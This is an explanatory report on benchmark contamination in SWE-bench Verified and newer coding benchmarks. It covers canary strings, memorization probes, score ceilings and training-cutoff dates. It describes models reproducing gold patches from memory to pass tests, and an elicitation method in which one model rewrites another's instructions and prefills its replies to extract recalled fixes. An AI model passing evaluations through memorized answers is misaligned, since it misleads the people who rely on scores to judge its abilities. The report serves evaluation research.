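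The drawback of a recent window is its small number of problems and models. The window for February 2026 contained 57 problems from 46 projects, and only 34 of the 97 leaderboard entries had scores for it, because the team stops running older models. Five runs can give a precise average for those 57 problems but little evidence about performance on others. The standard error for the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 0.66 percentage points. If the 57 problems were a random sample of recent issues, the uncertainty from the choice of problems alone would be about six points for a model with that score.

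The scaffold has also changed. In February 2026, the team removed a worked example from the instructions and dropped the limit of 80 steps per problem. For some instances, it began giving agents the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call directly. This makes the tests fairer but gives the agent more information than the original issue did. A rise in scores between January and March 2026 could come from these changes as easily as from better models.

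SWE-rebench also includes commercial agents such as Claude Code and Codex for reference, marked in orange because they use their own scaffolds. The team turns off web search for these agents because they could otherwise look up the fix. Even the newest instances come from issues that somebody has already resolved, so the fixes are public.

SWE-rebench has also slipped from its monthly schedule, though less than SWE-bench-Live. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that an update with 110 Python problems covered March, April and part of May 2026, and that the team had switched from small monthly updates to larger batches. Badertdinov (2026), in *SWE-rebench-07-2026*, published 111 hard problems from the July edition. The problems are in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript, with only 20 in Python.

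The table compares the three benchmarks.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 | 1,890 in Python (2025); 1,077 in other languages and 65 for Windows (November 2026) | 860 in Python (June 2026); other languages in the July 2026 edition |
| Issue dates | 2023 or earlier | Python: January 2024 to August 2025 | Monthly splits, with an edition for July 2026 |
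| Projects | 12 | 223 in Python, 431 in MultiLang | 169 in the first release |
| Checking | Three developers reviewed each instance | Repeated test runs; a language model also screens the verified split and the 2026 sets | Test runs, plus quality labels from a model trained on Verified's human reviews |
| Updates | None | Plan of 50 Python issues a month, with no change from September 2025 to March 2026; lite and verified splits frozen | Monthly at first, larger batches since spring 2026 |
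| Scaffold | Any on the full leaderboard; mini-SWE-agent in the default view | Any; teams submit their own results | One for all models; commercial agents listed for reference |

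## What counts as contamination

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench collect new issues because models may have been trained on older ones. A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data contains the benchmark's instances, their fixes, or text that reveals those fixes. This definition does not require that the model memorized the material, meaning that it can reproduce specific parts of it, or that memorization raised its score.

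Some researchers define contamination by its effect on scores. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, call a model contaminated only if it scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on similar tasks would predict. They argue that exposure alone tells us little, because training sets are so large that some exposure is almost certain. This is a fair point about SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes have been public for years. But a model can be trained on an answer without scoring higher as a result, and describing that case requires separate words for exposure and its effect.

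### What the model may have seen

A fix can reach the training data in several ways, and some help a model much more than others.

| What the model saw | What it can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The repository's code before the fix | Where things are and how the project does them |
| Later versions of the project | The fix in place, usually with its tests |
| Release notes | The names and behaviour of new features, without the code |
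| The issue thread | The cause of the bug and sometimes a proposed fix |
| The pull request | The gold patch and the tests |
| The benchmark files | The issue, gold patch and tests together, under the instance's name |
| Published agent runs | Other agents' searches, mistakes and passing patches |
| Training tasks from the same repositories | Practice at fixing similar bugs in the same code |

A model's recall of the code from before the fix isn't contamination in itself, because every agent receives that code. Tests of recall can fail to separate the old code from the fix. In one example that OpenAI presents as strong contamination, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code connected with astropy-13236, an instance from an astronomy library. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they are in the agent's copy of the repository. Quoting them shows that the model could recall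 the old code, but not that it could recall the fix.

A developer could train a model on the 1,794 instances of the original SWE-bench that are not in Verified, which come from the same 12 projects. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) would call this domain-level contamination, because the training and test tasks come from the same source. Practice on other Django bugs doesn't by itself reveal the fix for django-11451, the login problem from 2019. But each training task comes with a copy of the repository, and any copy of Django from after that fix contains it, even if nothing in the copy mentions SWE-bench.

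Teams also publish what their agents did. Aggarwal and Hu collected more than 2,000 failed patches from the Verified leaderboard, which also has the successful ones. *TensorBench* (2026) warns that task descriptions, records of agents' steps and successful patches can all enter later training data. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) adds two routes that are harder to see. A model trained on another model's output inherits that model's contamination, and a company that runs a closed model may train on the test material evaluators send to it.

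A model can memorize a fix that differs from the gold patch, or even one that is wrong. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the issue from astropy-7606 in five separate sessions. The model wrote practically the same patch each time, but it was not the gold patch. Song suspects that the model had memorized a different fix, possibly from a community discussion. In five further runs with the repository, the model never resolved the instance.

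*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by which remedies fail against it. Keeping a test set private keeps its items out of training data, but not the documents they came from. SWE-bench is an extreme example because the tickets, pull requests and later releases would still have been online if Jimenez and colleagues had never published their benchmark files.

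### Why canary strings don't protect old issues

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find any document containing it and discard it from their training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The post reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string, so documents containing it evidently reached their training data. Those documents may have discussed the string without including the tasks.

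The method works only if every copy carries the string. SWE-bench can't meet this condition, because its material is older than the benchmark. It can mark its own files, but not a ticket archive from 2019 or other people's copies of Django. Anyone who copies code from the project itself gets a version without the string. *AgentSeal*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, found text from the gold patch outside the original repository for 234 of them (32%). Such copies can be in forks, mirrors, course projects and evaluation repositories. The audit could not date them, so it doesn't show that any model trained on them.

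Google looks for the text of benchmark questions instead of canary strings. A commenter on the LessWrong post with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this approach because it also catches copies without the string. According to the post, the approach misses benchmarks Google hasn't thought of and discussions that give an answer without repeating the question.

Filtering by text is also difficult for SWE-bench because Django releases contain the fixes but not the issues. A filter for issue text would miss these releases, and filtering out the fixes would mean removing part of every Django release since 2019, even though a coding model is supposed to learn Django. OpenAI recommends password protection and strict filtering by canary string, which can help with newly written tasks. Jacovi and colleagues also advise against using test data that appears online with its solution, which would rule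 out all resolved GitHub issues.

### Scores can be too high for other reasons

Sometimes the issue itself contains the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote in the SWE-agent scaffold and that passed all the tests in the original SWE-bench. For 82 of these patches (32.67%), the solution was already in the issue or its comments. The issue for sympy-16669, for example, included the exact code change.

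Human checking didn't remove these instances from Verified. Aleithan and colleagues found the same problem there in 37 of 112 passing patches (33%). Reviewers judged whether each issue was clear enough, and including the fix makes an issue clearer. The share that helped an agent may be lower, because the study also counted solutions in comments, which the standard set-up doesn't show to the agent.

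Using newer issues doesn't solve this problem, because their text can reveal the fix just as easily. Including such issues isn't always a flaw, since users do suggest fixes in real bug reports. But the score is misleading if readers take it as evidence that the agent worked out every fix itself.

A patch copied from the issue can also look like one recalled from training. The prompt for django-11451 contained Augustin's ticket, which suggests the same two-line check as the gold patch. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five identical patches for this issue, and Song counts this as recall, but a model that had never seen the fix could have copied the check from the ticket each time.

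An agent may also find the answer during the run, for instance in version history left in its container or on the web. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a property of the individual run, because the same benchmark can be secure in one set-up and not in another. Blocking such access does not remove what the model learned in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* locks down its test environment but acknowledges that the fixes are older than the models.

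A team can raise its score on a fixed test set without changing the model's training data, by adjusting the scaffold's prompts and tools until the score on the 500 instances goes up. Some of that gain may not carry over to other issues. Results on Verified alone can't show how much of the improvement across EPAM's three entries would carry over. Dekoninck and colleagues would count any part that doesn't as contamination, but a definition based on exposure would not. A lower score on new issues could therefore reflect tuning instead of memory.

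### Inflation is a comparison with a model that doesn't exist

The amount that contamination adds to a score is its inflation:

inflation = the model's score − the score the same model would have had without the exposure

We can't infer how much a score is inflated from a high rate of exposure, or even of recall. Suppose a model has seen the fixes for 300 of the 500 Verified instances (60%) and resolves 270 of those 300. If it would have resolved 240 of them without having seen the fixes, exposure raised its score on the full benchmark by 30 instances, or 6 percentage points.

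Nobody can observe the second score in the formula without training the model again without the exposure. This would be enormously expensive, and the developer would first have to decide what to remove. Removing only the pull requests would leave the fixes in the training data, because later releases contain them. Removing those releases too would take away much of what the model knows about Django in general. Each choice would give a different figure for the inflation, measuring the effect of a slightly different exposure.

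Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by training small models with and without the test data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six maths and science benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean one 42.5%. The gain ranged from nothing on one maths competition to 18 points on another. Contamination can therefore inflate scores substantially, but training on three copies of a test is very different from training a frontier model on data with a few old bug fixes scattered through it.

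For models that already exist, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how much contamination has inflated a score by using other models to work out how scores on a second, similar benchmark usually relate to scores on the original. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the second benchmark should score about 37% on the original. The tested model actually scores 72%, so they estimate the inflation at 35 points. The method corrects for one benchmark being harder than the other. But if the other models have seen the answers too, it measures only how much more the tested model gained than they did. This is a serious limitation for Verified, because every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks.

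In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions (so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug. The tasks and the program's behaviour stayed the same. On Verified, the resolved rates of three models fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model's rate fell by 14.4 points on the 300 instances with the strongest evidence of recall. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, while rewording the issue made almost no difference.

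Strange names might make even unfamiliar code harder to work with. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 SWE-rebench instances created after its release. It resolved 17.27%, or 19 instances, both with and without the disguise. This supports their view that the disguise mainly removes familiarity, but the evidence is weak because the sample is small. The same model lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and a proportional loss here would have been only four or five instances, which chance could hide. The experiment also can't separate memory of a particular fix from general knowledge of the project, since the disguise obscures both.

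Developers can also compare passing patches with the gold patch and set aside those that look memorized. Simple text comparison is unreliable. In an example from *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of security fixes, an agent added the same check in the same place as the developer but worded the error messages differently. The agent may have remembered the patch imperfectly, or the check may have been the obvious fix. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more careful method, in which a Claude model estimates how likely each patch is to come from memory and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce.

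Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when the company excluded the flagged problems. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, criticizes the company for not saying which problems it had flagged. Even a full list wouldn't show how much memorization inflated the scores, because excluding a problem doesn't show whether the model would have solved it without remembering it.

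### Which knowledge makes a score misleading

A model might learn Django as well as an experienced contributor, including where the login code is, how Django names things and what its tests usually check. This would raise its score on Verified, where nearly half the instances come from Django. But Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score without the ability the score is supposed to show. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) makes the similar point that training data can raise a score simply by helping the model generalise.

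This model's score is not misleading for a team that maintains Django, because the team wants an agent with that knowledge, but it may be far too optimistic for a company with a private codebase. Chen and colleagues give an example of how much familiarity can help. On the instance django-11999, an agent took 37 actions with the ordinary code and 217 with the disguised version, and submitted the same patch both times.

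The comparison with a human contributor breaks down because somebody fixing a Django bug in 2019 knew only the project as it was then, while a model trained in 2025 may also have learned what the developers did next. GPT-5.2 had that advantage on django-14725, the instance with the unstated `edit_only` parameter. OpenAI concludes from the model's reasoning that it had learned the release notes, which describe changes to Django but don't contain the patch. The model also identified the code as a development version of Django 4.1, in which the parameter might not exist yet, and began adding it.

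That knowledge would be useful to someone writing a website with Django today. But it makes the score misleading as evidence that the agent can build a feature from a description, because the agent knew a design decision that the description left open. The instance is one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. If the model solved all 31 from memory, memory would account for 6.2 points of its score on Verified, though some may have been lucky guesses.

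A model may also be able to recite a fix that it would have found anyway. GPT-5.2 can recite the two lines for django-11451, but the ticket includes them as a suggestion, so a capable agent would probably resolve the instance without any memory of it. If so, the model has seen and memorized the fix, but this does not inflate its resolved rate. Estimates of time and cost could still be misleading if recall lets the agent skip work it would need to do on an unfamiliar problem.

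Reciting a fix doesn't guarantee that a model passes the tests either. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the model put the two lines too early in the function, which would break logging in by e-mail. An agent with access to the repository could run Django's existing test for this, see the failure and move the lines.

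## Evidence that models remember the older issues

Frontier model developers don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can't search it for fixes to the older issues. Instead, the researchers withhold something a model would normally need, such as the code, and see whether it still answers correctly. A correct answer is evidence of memory only if the model couldn't have worked it out from the prompt. To help check this, researchers can ask the same question about issues the model is less likely to have seen.

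### Naming the file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file contained the problem. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the instances in SWE-bench Verified.

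Sometimes a good knowledge of the project is enough to guess which file contains the bug. In one instance, a user reports that scikit-learn's `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects an option called `store_cv_values`. Anyone who knows the library would look in the ridge regression file, even if they had never seen the bug before.

Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 200 SWE-bench instances from outside Verified, 217 newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, and 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Because some issues include the file's name, they also calculated the results without issues that contain a file path or an import statement. The averages in this table come from the values in the paper's charts.

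| Issues | Number | o3 | Average of ten models | Average without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |

The paper's text and charts differ in places. For the newer issues, the range across the models is 50% to 68% in the text but 43% to 59% in the chart. For the other projects, the maximum is 53% in the text and 56% in the chart.

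Memory of the old issues fits models' results on newer issues better than familiarity with the projects does. If models did well on Verified because they know Django and SymPy, they should do almost as well on newer issues from those projects. Instead, their average falls to 50%, the same as on projects that SWE-bench doesn't use. Liang and colleagues see the low results on other projects as a sign that models are especially familiar with the SWE-bench projects. But that familiarity should also have helped with the newer issues, and there is little sign that it did.

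Liang and colleagues also suggest that models have memorized Verified more thoroughly than the rest of SWE-bench, but the evidence is weak. The averages differ by only three or four points, and by about two without the issues that contain paths or imports. Reviewers chose the Verified issues for their clarity, and a clear issue makes the right file easier to identify.

The comparison between the rest of SWE-bench and the newer issues avoids this problem, because reviewers didn't approve either set. All ten models did worse on the newer issues, by 9 to 19 points, but the ten results aren't independent because every model was tested on the same 217 issues. Those issues may also come from a different mix of projects than the rest of SWE-bench, and Liang and colleagues don't report results by project. Projects also add and move files, and a model can't name a file that didn't exist when its training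 data was collected.

The gap may also understate how much the models remember the older issues. Most of the "newer" issues date from after the original SWE-bench was collected in 2023, but not necessarily from after each model's training. The models came out between mid-2024 and mid-2025, so some may have learned the newer fixes too.

### Rewriting the fixed code

A file path is only a small part of a fix. In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes. They gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the deleted functions, and asked it to write those functions. They measured how many of the five-token sequences in its answer, such as `if username is None or`, also appear in the developers' fixed version.

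For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects. The other models had lower overlaps (o3-mini's was 3.6% on Verified), but all eight models tested had a lower overlap on the newer issues than on Verified.

A model's answer can overlap heavily with the fixed version of a function even if the model doesn't remember the fix, because most gold patches change only a few lines and the old version is usually very similar. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both versions. On Verified, the Claude models' answers overlapped with the fixed version by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points more than with the old one. For the OpenAI models, the difference was generally less than 2 points. So most of the 34.9% comes from code that both versions share, which an agent would have in its copy of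 the repository.

In the small remainder, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the version before the fix on the newer issues. We would expect this if they had seen the fixes for the older issues but not those for the newer ones. The issue text also pushes a model towards the fixed version, but it does this for old and new issues alike, so it can't easily explain the difference.

Liang and colleagues also tested the models without the issue, showing them only the lines just before a passage that the gold patch changes and asking them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified instances, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini.

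When a model writes part of a fix without being told what the bug is, it may be predicting the code rather than remembering it. The changed passage may be a single predictable line, and a stronger model is also better at predicting code that was not in its training data. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so there is no rate for newer issues to compare with the Verified rate.

### Asking models what they remember

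OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every instance in Verified. For each instance, GPT-5 had the name, issue, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach after each answer, rewrite the other model's instructions and write the opening words of that model's reply.

After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information the reply contained about the instance. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

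OpenAI published one example for each model. The most convincing is Gemini's answer about django-11099. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The fix replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

GPT-5 gave Gemini only the name of the instance, which consists of the project's name and a number. Gemini described the bug and wrote both changes correctly, with the right line numbers. Nobody could work out the bug from its number, so Gemini must have learned the connection in training. It got the issue's title slightly wrong, giving "UsernameValidator allows trailing newlines" where the original has "trailing newline in usernames".

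The evidence from django-11451, the login problem, is weaker. GPT-5.2 received most of the issue's title as a hint, including that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. A capable model could infer half of the fix from that. The other half, the check for a missing password, suggests memory because the hint doesn't mention it.

For astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted code that the gold patch deletes, so this example shows only that it remembered the old code.

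OpenAI concludes that all three models saw at least some of the problems and solutions in training. But it didn't publish an overall rate, so we can't tell whether it chose its examples from a handful of strong ones or from hundreds. The examples are also unrepresentative, because the search was designed to find the most revealing of up to 15 replies.

OpenAI used the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model produced a complete gold patch word for word. The comparison is useful, but Pro's patches are larger and often span several files, so they would be harder to recite even if a model had seen them just as often.

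Chen and colleagues do give rates for Verified. In their experiment, human experts broke each issue into pieces of information and ordered them from broad to specific. The model began with the instance's name and a few broad pieces, without the code, gold patch or tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details that were not yet in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the issue or asked the model for something more concrete. They sorted the results into four levels:

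- no useful recall
- recall of an affected file, function or other name
- recall of how the fix works
- recall of actual code from the patch, or of details of the tests

For every model tested, more than 65% of the 500 instances (over 325) showed signs of leakage, and more than 18% (over 90) reached the last level.

The 65% is easy to overinterpret because it includes cases where a model only named the right file. Liang and colleagues found that models could do that for about half of the newer issues. Each additional piece of the issue also makes the remaining details easier to infer. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on newer issues, which would have shown how often good guesses count as recall.

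The 18% is better evidence because it requires specific code or test details. But someone who correctly works out a one-line fix will often write the same line as the developer.

### Solving the same issue five times

Song tried to catch memory at work while a model was writing a fix. The idea is that a model that remembers a fix will write the same patch every time, while a model that works it out will vary its approach. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine issues from Verified, each in five separate sessions, with the issue text but no repository. The 45 sets of results went into this formula:

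contamination score = 0.5 × similarity to the gold patch + 0.3 × similarity among the five patches + 0.2 × (1 − variation in similarity to the gold patch)

Each similarity runs from 0 to 1, and Song treats a total of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination. Django-11451 scored 1.000 and django-11099 scored 0.956. For each, the model wrote five identical patches without any explanation beforehand. Astropy-7606 scored 0.641, and the model kept repeating a patch that differed from the gold patch. The other six instances scored between 0.368 and 0.529 and took the model about 18 seconds on average, compared with 6 seconds for the three that Song considers contaminated.

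In separate runs with the repository, all ten attempts at the two Django instances passed, and all 35 attempts at the other seven failed.

Nine instances and one model are too few to support a general conclusion. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that the Django fixes are easy. Each changes or adds only two lines, so a capable model might well write the same patch every time without having seen it. Song chose the comparison group from instances that fewer than half of the public leaderboard submissions solve. Harder problems leave more room for different answers, take longer and fail more often, whether or not the model has memorized anything. The formula doesn't correct for this difference in difficulty, and it gives five identical patches 0.5 points even if they look nothing like the gold patch.

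Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and uncontaminated instances, with a p-value of about 0.012, but formed these groups after seeing how the model behaved. The original list of instances suspected of contamination included astropy-13236, which scored 0.509, lower than two of the instances that weren't on the list. A fairer test would compare the old Django fixes with equally short fixes for issues newer than the model.

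Opus 4.6 wrote five different fixes for astropy-13236, and Song takes this as evidence that OpenAI's label doesn't apply to the newer model. The two findings don't conflict, because OpenAI had shown that Opus 4.5 remembered the old code, not the fix.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

The scores provide another argument that models remember the issues. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 instances it audited. If no one could solve those 82 fairly, a model could not fairly score above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

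In February 2026 the best reported score was 80.9%, still below this ceiling. In April, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9%, averaged over five trials, in the system card (technical report) released with Claude Mythos Preview. This score equals an average of 469.5 resolved instances per trial. Even if the model resolved all 418 instances outside the flawed group, it must have resolved an average of 51.5 of the 82 flawed ones. If it resolved 95% of the 418, it must have resolved about 72 of the 82.

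GPT-5.2 solved 31 instances that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including django-14725, whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't mention. Memory would explain how models keep passing tests that require details missing from the issue.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a flawed instance is impossible to solve fairly. OpenAI called these instances "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve, so some may be solvable, and o3 may have solved some of them occasionally in its 64 runs.

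An agent can also guess a name from the project's conventions, as with `get_annotation` in pylint-4551. A thorough agent can pass a wide test by fixing more than the issue describes. In the SymPy instance, it might notice that `nthroot_mod` doesn't work when p isn't prime and fix that too. Stronger models are probably better at both, so their scores could exceed 83.6% without remembering the issues.

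SWE-Bench Pro gives another reason for caution. Roughly 30% of its tasks are broken, which by the same reasoning would put the ceiling near 70%, but *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 80.3%. When OpenAI questioned models, it found that they recalled much less of Pro than of Verified. Either agents can often pass a broken task without remembering the fix, or models remember more of Pro than the questioning revealed. Some of the broken tasks may also have tests that are too lenient, which wouldn't lower the ceiling.

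The argument would be stronger if it relied only on instances where the tests contradict the issue. In pylint-4661, for example, the issue and the tests specify different directories, so an agent that resolved it would probably have needed to remember the answer or have some other access to it. None of the top 30 submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied resolved it.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't easily check how newer models do on the other flawed instances.

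### What developers find in their own models' patches

Anthropic looked for signs of memorization in the patches that its models wrote for Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. A Claude model estimated how likely each patch was to come from memory by looking for copied code where other approaches would have worked, and for distinctive comments that matched the original. A simpler program also searched for long stretches of copied comments. If either check flagged a single attempt by any model, Anthropic excluded that instance for all of them.

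Anthropic repeated the comparison with stricter and looser limits on the estimated probability. At its reference limit of 0.7, it excluded 8% to 15% of each benchmark's instances, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On Verified, where Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%, the lead was therefore still at least 9.6 points, compared with 13.1 originally.

The individual scores are more ambiguous. As Anthropic added the flagged instances back, the older models' scores fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. So the flagged instances were harder than the rest for the older models, but apparently not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the more difficult ones. It may also have been capable enough to solve them without having memorized them.

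This is good evidence that copied patches don't account for most of Mythos Preview's lead, but weaker evidence about how inflated either model's score is, because both models may have learned many of the same fixes. The method can also miss memorization when a model reproduces what a fix does in different code, as GPT-5.2 could with `edit_only`. Anthropic points to similar gains on internal benchmarks that aren't in any training data, but outsiders can't check those.

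Other announcements give much less detail. Ganhotra quotes a footnote in the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in the same three benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 notes beside the model's Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Such a note warns readers but doesn't tell them how much memorization affects the score. Ganhotra argues that developers should publish the results of their checks and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

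Even when the patches are available, it is hard to tell how much similarity is suspicious. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared passing patches with reference solutions on a different set of tasks. On tasks that involved reorganizing code, an average of 51% of the distinct lines added in either patch appeared in both for Opus 4.6, and 35% for GPT-5.4. On tasks that involved writing new tests, the averages for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were only 8% to 11%.

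Raghavendra and colleagues see no sign of widespread copying, which would produce many values near 1. But the average would still be about 0.51 if a fifth of the patches were exact copies and the rest had a similarity of 0.39. The large difference between the two kinds of task also suggests that similarity depends on how much freedom the task leaves. Many of the reorganizing tasks specify the functions the new code must provide, so some overlap is unavoidable. A patch for a tightly specified bug can look copied for the same reason.

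### Recalling a fix and using it

A model that recalls a fix may not have needed the memory to solve the issue, and most of these experiments test recall under unusual conditions. An agent working on an instance has the repository, and can find the right file by searching for a function's name or running the failing code.

In Chen and colleagues' set-up, GPT-5.1 resolved 44.6% of the SWE-bench Verified instances, while more than 65% showed signs of leakage. So for at least 20% of the benchmark, or about 100 instances, the model showed signs of having seen the task and still failed it.

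Anthropic describes a case in which the model worked out, built and tested its own solution to a benchmark problem, and only then seemed to recall the original fix. The patch it submitted had exactly the same helper functions as the original. Anyone who looked only at that patch would suspect that the model had passed by copying, but its own solution might have passed as well.

The clearest evidence that models remember the older issues is still django-14725, where GPT-5.2 mentioned the required `edit_only` parameter while solving the instance. Memory probably helped the model pass, but this is a single case.

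To find out how common this is, researchers would need to know whether a model succeeds more often on the instances it remembers. OpenAI says it found evidence of this but gives no figures. A simple comparison would be misleading because short, easy fixes, such as the two Django fixes that Opus 4.6 repeated word for word, are easier both to recite and to work out. Chen and colleagues have recall levels and test results for the same instances, so they could compare remembered and unremembered instances that the 2024 reviewers expected to take about the same time to fix.

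## Why issues newer than the training data test generalisation

A model generalises when it resolves issues it could not have seen in training. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but they can use dates to test for this. If a developer first wrote a fix in October, a model whose training data ends in June can't have memorised it. LiveCodeBench used dates this way for programming puzzles before SWE-bench-Live existed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and GPT-4o did worse on puzzles published after their cutoffs.

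### New by date, repository or language

An issue is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data in some stated respect. For coding agents, that can be its date, its repository, or its language or platform.

SWE-rebench listed the instance sympy-28660 among the hardest of November 2025. The issue is new to a model trained on data up to the middle of that year, but the repository is not. SymPy is one of the 12 SWE-bench projects, so the model was probably trained on its code, its documentation and years of its fixes. The same would be true of a new Django issue.

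An issue can be new to a model mainly because the model has seen little about its repository. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 304 issues, 21 of them from the small library dataclasses-jsonschema. The newest of the 304 is from August 2025, so all of them are old for a model with a 2026 training cutoff. But the model has probably seen far less about dataclasses-jsonschema than about Django. Newness by repository is usually a matter of degree, since most public code could be in the training data.

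An issue's programming language and platform can also test generalisation, separately from its age. SWE-bench has a Multilingual set with 300 instances in nine programming languages. These may be unfamiliar to an agent tuned on Python issues, even if the model saw every fix in training. The Windows set of SWE-bench-Live can be similarly unfamiliar to an agent tuned only on Linux.

Only newness by date ensures that a model hasn't memorised the fix. The other two kinds of newness test whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar code. A model might resolve a new SymPy issue because its training data included a lot of SymPy code, then do badly on a project that rarely appeared in that data.

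### The argument from dates

The case for using new issues to measure contamination has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the fix for an issue appeared after a model's cutoff, the fix was not in the training data.
2. New and old issues are otherwise alike.
3. So if the model scores lower on new issues, the difference is the inflation of its score on old ones.

A score on issues newer than the training data is informative because the model must have resolved them without recalling their fixes. The gap between its scores on old and new issues measures inflation only if the two sets are equally hard. Suppose a model resolves 75% of the old issues and 60% of the new ones. If the new issues are harder, and a model that had seen neither set would score 10 points lower on them, only 5 of the 15 points are inflation.

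### When the training data really ends

Showing that an issue is newer than a model's training data requires an accurate cutoff date, but developers use "cutoff" to mean different things. Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The training data can continue past that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says its training data runs to July 2025. Anyone who relied on the February date would treat five months of issues as new even though the model may have trained on their fixes.

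A model's stated training cutoff may not be exact either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing models' predictions of future events, warns that developers don't intend their published cutoffs to separate training data from test data. A cutoff may cover only pretraining, the first stage of training. The paper finds that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

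Post-training can add newer material. Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through "substantial post-training", and that its training data includes text generated by other models and may include users' feedback and bug reports. Anthropic doesn't date this material, but if some of it is newer than the pretraining data, it could contain fixes for recent issues.

A model's knowledge can also end before its reported cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well models predict versions of the same document from different months. The version a model predicts best gives its effective cutoff, which often differed greatly from the reported one. One reason is that a web crawl from a given month contains many older pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used questions about dated events and found that GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff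 of July 2024. The model's own answer was September 2021, so asking a model for its cutoff isn't a reliable check.

If a model's effective cutoff is earlier than its stated one, the new issues are still uncontaminated, but some of the "old" issues come from months that its training data barely covers. The difference between the scores on old and new issues may then understate how much exposure inflates the score on well-known issues.

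Even with an exact cutoff, a fix may be older than its date suggests. A pull request is usually public from the day a developer opens it, and it can wait months for review before being merged. A developer may also write a fix first and file the issue afterwards to document it, or fix a bug in the development version of a project before a user of the stable version reports it. In both cases, the fix can predate the cutoff even if the issue was filed after it.

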